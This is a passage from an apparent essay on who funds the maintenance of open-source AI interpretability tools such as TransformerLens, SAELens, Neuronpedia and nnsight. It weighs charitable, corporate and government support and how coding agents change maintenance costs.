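Meyer's less certain grant, $90,000 for a year as primary maintainer of TransformerLens, gives a realistic value for $C$. If the owners of the 500 public code repositories that depend on the library split this equally, each would pay $180 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that good maintenance saves each owner eight hours a year, valued at $50 an hour. Each owner would gain $400, and together they would gain $200,000, more than twice the cost.

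Every owner would still do better to let the others pay. If the maintainer stays, an owner who contributed is $220 ahead and one who didn't is $400 ahead. Contributing makes sense only if the money is likely to decide whether the maintainer stays. If the chance of that is $p$, the owner gains by paying when

$$400\,p > 180$$

which means a chance above 45%. With 500 possible contributors, the chance that any one of them is decisive will usually be tiny.

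Collecting the money would also be expensive. If each payment took the payer and the recipient an hour each, again at $50 an hour, collecting $90,000 through 500 payments would cost $50,000. Many of the repositories probably belong to students, and a university researcher with $180 to spare may have no budget to donate it from.

Software with far more users has the same difficulty. The Open Source Endowment, a new fund for maintainers of critical open-source projects, says businesses would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. It launched with about $700,000 from more than 60 founding donors, several of whom had started software companies. If it spent 5% of that a year, a common rate for endowments, it would have $35,000 a year for all of open source, enough to pay one maintainer earning $90,000 a year for less than five months.

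A few large users of TransformerLens may gain enough from it to justify paying the full $90,000 themselves. In a comment on Manifund, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali listed Meta's research arm and Model Evaluation & Threat Research, which tests AI systems, among the owners of code that depends on it. A company with six researchers who cost $300,000 each would recover the $90,000 if a library saved them 5% of their time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire have all paid to build their own software of this kind, but they designed it for their own models and machines and mostly kept it private. The organisations with the most to gain from a good library are therefore the most able to do without the shared version, which leaves the cost to people who would each save a few hundred dollars.

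### What else existed when the grants arrived

In July 2023, when Austin Chen gave Neuronpedia its first $2,500, OpenAI had already published a method for automatically explaining GPT-2's neurons. Lin built the site on OpenAI's code and data, and on data from Neuroscope, Nanda's earlier collection of the texts that activate each neuron. So a company had paid for part of the starting material. But no service existed that would keep accepting other people's results, and Lin had nobody to pay for one. He was willing to sell equity to investors but doubted that an AI safety game would return more than the stock market.

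When Meyer's first stipend came a month later, the first code for NDIF's server was a few weeks old, the federal award was nine months away, and Google's release of Gemma Scope was almost a year away. Neuronpedia's money ran out in February 2024, three months before the federal award.

The lapses are better evidence of a gap than the dates are, because they show who helped when a working tool was in trouble. Lin paid for Neuronpedia until the Long-Term Future Fund (since closed) made a grant. In 2025 Nanda used a charitable budget to fund the rewrite of TransformerLens, and then to find a new researcher for SAELens. No company or government agency is known to have rescued any of these projects. Lin also applied to OpenAI, which may be an exception, but no source records a payment.

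A company or government that hadn't funded these tools by 2024 might have done so later, but the delay would still have mattered. Without Neuronpedia, Google would have had to release Gemma Scope without dashboards or build its own site.

### Code, hosting and trained weights

Researchers had other options for code, including PyTorch's own hooks and laboratory libraries such as baukit and pyvene. The government also meant to pay for code. The award record on HigherGov lists an open-source research library as one of NDIF's three main components, alongside the shared computers and a training programme. Some of the alternatives have since started to merge with that library, nnsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Zhengxuan Wu for a version of pyvene that runs on nnsight, and Callum McDougall for an nnsight tutorial in the ARENA course, which had been teaching with TransformerLens.

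If no charity had paid for TransformerLens, researchers would probably still have had a maintained library by 2024 or 2025. But they would have lacked its shared hook names during the early work on sparse autoencoders, and everyone who had already written code for it would have had to switch to another library.

Volunteers might also have maintained it. The best evidence is that Jonah Larson finished version 3.0 in 2026 with no known grant. But Larson took over a rewrite that was well advanced, and donors had paid for at least part of that work. Meyer reported in the last Manifund update that the test version already covered 90% of uses and could in theory load almost 5,000 models. The backlog of unreviewed fixes in early 2024 is also some evidence that volunteers would have struggled to maintain it.

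SAELens is harder to judge. Any group that trains autoencoders can write its own training code, and several have. The benefit of a shared library is that other people can load the results, and Google relied on SAELens for this with Gemma Scope 2. Google could easily have published its own loader, but it would presumably have loaded only Google's autoencoders.

Charitable funding made the clearest difference in hosting, through its support for Neuronpedia. Companies host viewers for their own releases, as Anthropic did for HeadVis, but they have little reason to include rivals' models. Without Neuronpedia, there would probably be several separate sites, each abandoned when its developers moved on. NDIF, a government-funded service, might eventually have added dashboards, since it already had the staff and GPUs.

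Neuronpedia might also have charged its users. One early player asked Lin to sell him a subscription, and Lin answered, "if only!" At $20 a month, covering the 2024 budget would have taken about 1,040 subscribers, nearly as many people as had joined NDIF's forum by mid-2026. That number is plausible for a successful product but was out of reach for a site mainly about GPT-2 Small. A paywall would also have kept out students and made links to dashboards much less useful.

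The case that trained weights need charitable funding is weak. Google paid for two suites that no charity had offered to fund, and Alibaba followed with a smaller set. Fudan University covered one of Meta's Llama models. A gap remains for models whose makers have published no such weights for them, such as Gemma 4 so far. A single researcher can fill part of that gap, but neither donors nor governments have offered to pay for a complete suite.

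nnsight and NDIF are the strongest evidence against a general claim that only philanthropy would pay. The NSF provided more than all the known charitable grants for the other tools combined, and a university cloud service, the New England Research Cloud, hosts NDIF's web front end.

### Research software with other donors

Scientific software outside AI safety gives some idea of what happens when no donor has a special reason to care. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, paid a developer with a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The grant ended in December 2025, and the developer's contract ended two months later. According to OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026), the Sloan Foundation had turned down a preliminary application, and the project no longer expected to find the $140,000 to $160,000 a year that a general developer costs. It cut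 its budget to about $50,000, with $30,000 for a managing director whose duties include fundraising, $20,000 for community support, and nothing for routine programming.

OpenRefine found that funders would now rather pay for well-defined technical work with milestones than for supporting a project over the long term. It plans to hire programmers when it wins a grant for a particular task. That may produce new features, but volunteers will have to fix any bugs that fall outside the funded tasks.

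The Sloan Foundation's refusal may have had little to do with OpenRefine's merits. The foundation says its programme mainly supports the institutions, tools and incentives around open source rather than individual projects. By spring, OpenRefine was preparing to apply to the Sovereign Tech Fellowship for money to coordinate its community (OpenRefine's *Funding opportunity*).

OpenRefine's case is not unusual. The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* reported that Neurodata Without Borders, a widely used standard for neuroscience data, would lose its main grant in March 2026 and might then go without maintenance. Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise* cites estimates that academics abandon many open-source projects within a few years. Struggling projects get more attention than stable ones, so these examples probably overstate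 the problem. But a year without updates would make an interpretability library much less useful, because it wouldn't support new models, while a data-cleaning program like OpenRefine could still clean data.

Companies sometimes do take over upkeep. In March 2023 Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which lets people run language models on ordinary computers. Three years later his company joined Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). Hugging Face has a business interest in llama.cpp because everyone who runs a model at home has to download one from somewhere. TransformerLens users also get models from Hugging Face, but the library has far fewer users. A company could adopt TransformerLens cheaply, and might do so for goodwill or to recruit people, but it would lose little business if the library decayed.

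Some funders deliberately pay for maintenance. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2024) says its programme for essential scientific software made 193 grants for maintenance, growth and community work. SciPy 2026's *Funding Scientific Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the programme's spending at $58 million over six years, which averages about $300,000 a grant. Its successor, the Open Source for Science Fund, began with $20 million in anchor funding from Biohub and Wellcome (Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026)). Research Software Kent's *Open Source for Science Fund* (2026) lists the first call's limits as $250,000 over two years for a specialised tool and $1 million for a foundational library. Even the lower limit would more than cover a maintainer at $90,000 a year, but the call was only open to the life sciences.

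This is still philanthropy, and it also depends on a small group. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded both Biohub and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and the new fund's director ran the old programme. If AI safety donors had stayed away, interpretability tools might have received other charitable money, but they would have competed for it with software that millions of scientists use.

Governments can pay for upkeep too. The newsletter OSS Funded (2026) reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund is giving KDE, which makes a free desktop for Linux computers, €1,285,200 over 2026 and 2027 to work on reliability and security. In the United States, the NSF has announced up to $40 million to help existing open-source research products become lasting projects, with individual awards of up to $1.5 million (NJIT's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*). TransformerLens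 or SAELens could plausibly fit that description, though a lone maintainer would first need an organisation to apply for them. The programme's latest deadlines are in September 2026 and March 2027, more than three years after Meyer's first stipend.

American funding is also less dependable than it was when NDIF won its award. The White House's 2027 budget again proposed cutting the NSF by more than half (NISO's *April Brings Funding Cut Proposals, Board Firings to the National Science Foundation* (2026)), though Congress makes the final decision. Grant conditions alone can also deter a project. pyOpenSci's *Building Resilience* (2026) recalls that the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the programming language behind all these tools, turned down million-dollar NSF funding because the agency no longer supported diversity work. Private foundations have warned that they can't replace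 federal science money. A retired foundation president quoted in Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) said they can only "fill gaps, not gulfs".

### What public computing programmes leave out

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) looks like the obvious public alternative. This American programme gives researchers and teachers access to computers, models and data from federal agencies and companies. Its pilot began in January 2024, a month before Neuronpedia ran out of money, and reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Its priorities include interpretability and open-source AI tools.

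But NAIRR provides computing and doesn't pay the people who use it. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have money for the research itself. Even if NAIRR had covered all the servers and databases in Lin's 2024 budget, Lin would still have needed at least $190,000 for taxes, contractors and living costs.

The NAIRR Pilot's rules also suit experiments better than websites. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) says that everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States and use up the allocation within 12 months. Decisions can take three months. Decode could reasonably ask for GPUs to label a new set of features, since that job has an end. A public site that serves visitors every day would need a new allocation each year, and would go offline if one arrived late. Company contributions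 can also stop. In January 2026 the programme listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA as paused.

In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent NAIRR operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national portal and provide training and user support. Much of the $7 million a year will presumably go to staff, who will maintain NAIRR but not its users' software. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending the award on research projects, on buying or running the main computers, or on competitions to choose new resources. The centre therefore could not use this money to adopt Neuronpedia.

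NDIF gets around these limits with two kinds of public money. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists it among the projects that use NAIRR's resources, while its own award pays the engineers. It is hard for a small team to get both, because each needs a separate application and an eligible institution. The government also pays for such staff elsewhere. One of its new data projects, led from Wisconsin, will receive $24.5 million over five years and supports more than 15 full-time employees (CHTC's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation's future data backbone*).

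In June 2026 the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge, a federal programme to fund university research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many problems important to national security get too little attention "because they lack immediate commercial applications". Projects are expected to receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year (Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026)). The largest award would pay a maintainer $90,000 a year for more than 30 years. Teams on one-year projects will want libraries that already work, and will have little reason to maintain them after the funding ends. Unless the programme reserves part of each award for shared software, it could increase maintainers' work more than their income.

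### What coding agents change

AI agents that write software make the tools cheaper to maintain, but also easier to do without. Suppose a maintainer who costs $90,000 spends half their time writing code, a quarter checking it and reviewing other people's changes, and a quarter answering users' questions. The split is a guess, but under it faster programming would save at most $45,000, because it reduces only the time spent writing code.

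| | Without agents | Writing takes a fifth of the time | The same, with twice as much to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | $45,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Checking and review | $22,500 | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| Users' questions | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Total | $90,000 | $54,000 | $76,500 |

The last column describes a real possibility, because contributors can use agents too. The SciPy 2026 session organisers say that AI has had a dramatic effect on projects' ability to vet contributions, and pyOpenSci describes maintainers with more code to review, much of it written by machines. Projects can also use agents to review code, at least where an automated test can settle the question.

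By March 2025 Lin had added files to Neuronpedia's code that coding agents can read to learn how the site works. Agents can ease the shortage of engineering time that limited the site's collaborations, but conversations with researchers about what a new method is supposed to show are still slow.

The effect on users may matter more to whether there is a gap. In the example above, each repository owner saved eight hours a year, worth $400, because somebody else maintained the library. If an agent can write and repair private hooks with one hour of supervision, the library saves each owner only that hour, worth $50. The 500 owners together would then gain $25,000, less than even the reduced cost of $54,000, so the time saved would no longer be enough on its own to justify paying for the shared library.

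The remaining value would be in having one version that people trust. Decode found wrong outputs in several established engines when it compared them with its own, and 500 private versions would contain more such errors, with fewer people looking for each one. Two papers might disagree only because they used different hooks. The value of a trusted version is hard to price, and the person who benefits is often a later reader who never installed the library, so users are especially unlikely to pay for it. Agents could therefore leave a smaller funding gap that is harder to close with contributions.

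Agents reduce hosting costs less than programming costs. An agent can write a website in an afternoon, but the GPUs behind it cost the same whoever wrote the code. If servers cost $48,000 of Neuronpedia's $250,000 budget and agents halved everything else, the total would fall to $149,000 and the servers' share would rise from 19% to 32%. Better software can reduce the number of GPUs a site needs, as Decode's new engine did, but cheap programming also leads to more tools that need hosting. Donors may therefore pay less for programmers and more for electricity and chips, which public programmes such as NAIRR are better equipped to provide.

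### The same people build, fund and use the tools

Much of the evidence for a gap comes from a few people who each have several roles. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, led the team that released Gemma Scope, recruited maintainers for two libraries and paid them from a charitable budget. McDougall built ARENA around TransformerLens, publicly supported Meyer's appeal, wrote the course's nnsight tutorial and later did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2. David Chanin maintains SAELens and is the only donor named on Decode's public donation page.

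This has advantages, since people who use a tool every day know which faults waste the most time. In his Neuronpedia appeal, Lin asked for this kind of help and listed too little blunt feedback first among the ways the project could fail.

Early funding protects a tool's users, but it also removes the best test of whether anyone else would have paid. Nanda suggested that Meyer apply and then supplied the whole minimum, so Meta, Redwood Research and the other organisations on Ali's list never had to decide whether to pay. They might have refused, or one of them might have given $13,000 within a week of a public warning that TransformerLens would stop supporting new models, since the sum is trivial for a company.

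The arrangement is worst for tools that nobody in this circle uses. A library popular with students in another country could pass the economic test easily and still have no one to recommend it. Counting users is an easy way to find such cases, and it has worked at least once. After Ali commented on Meyer's appeal with the figure of 500 repositories, Chen thanked him and donated.
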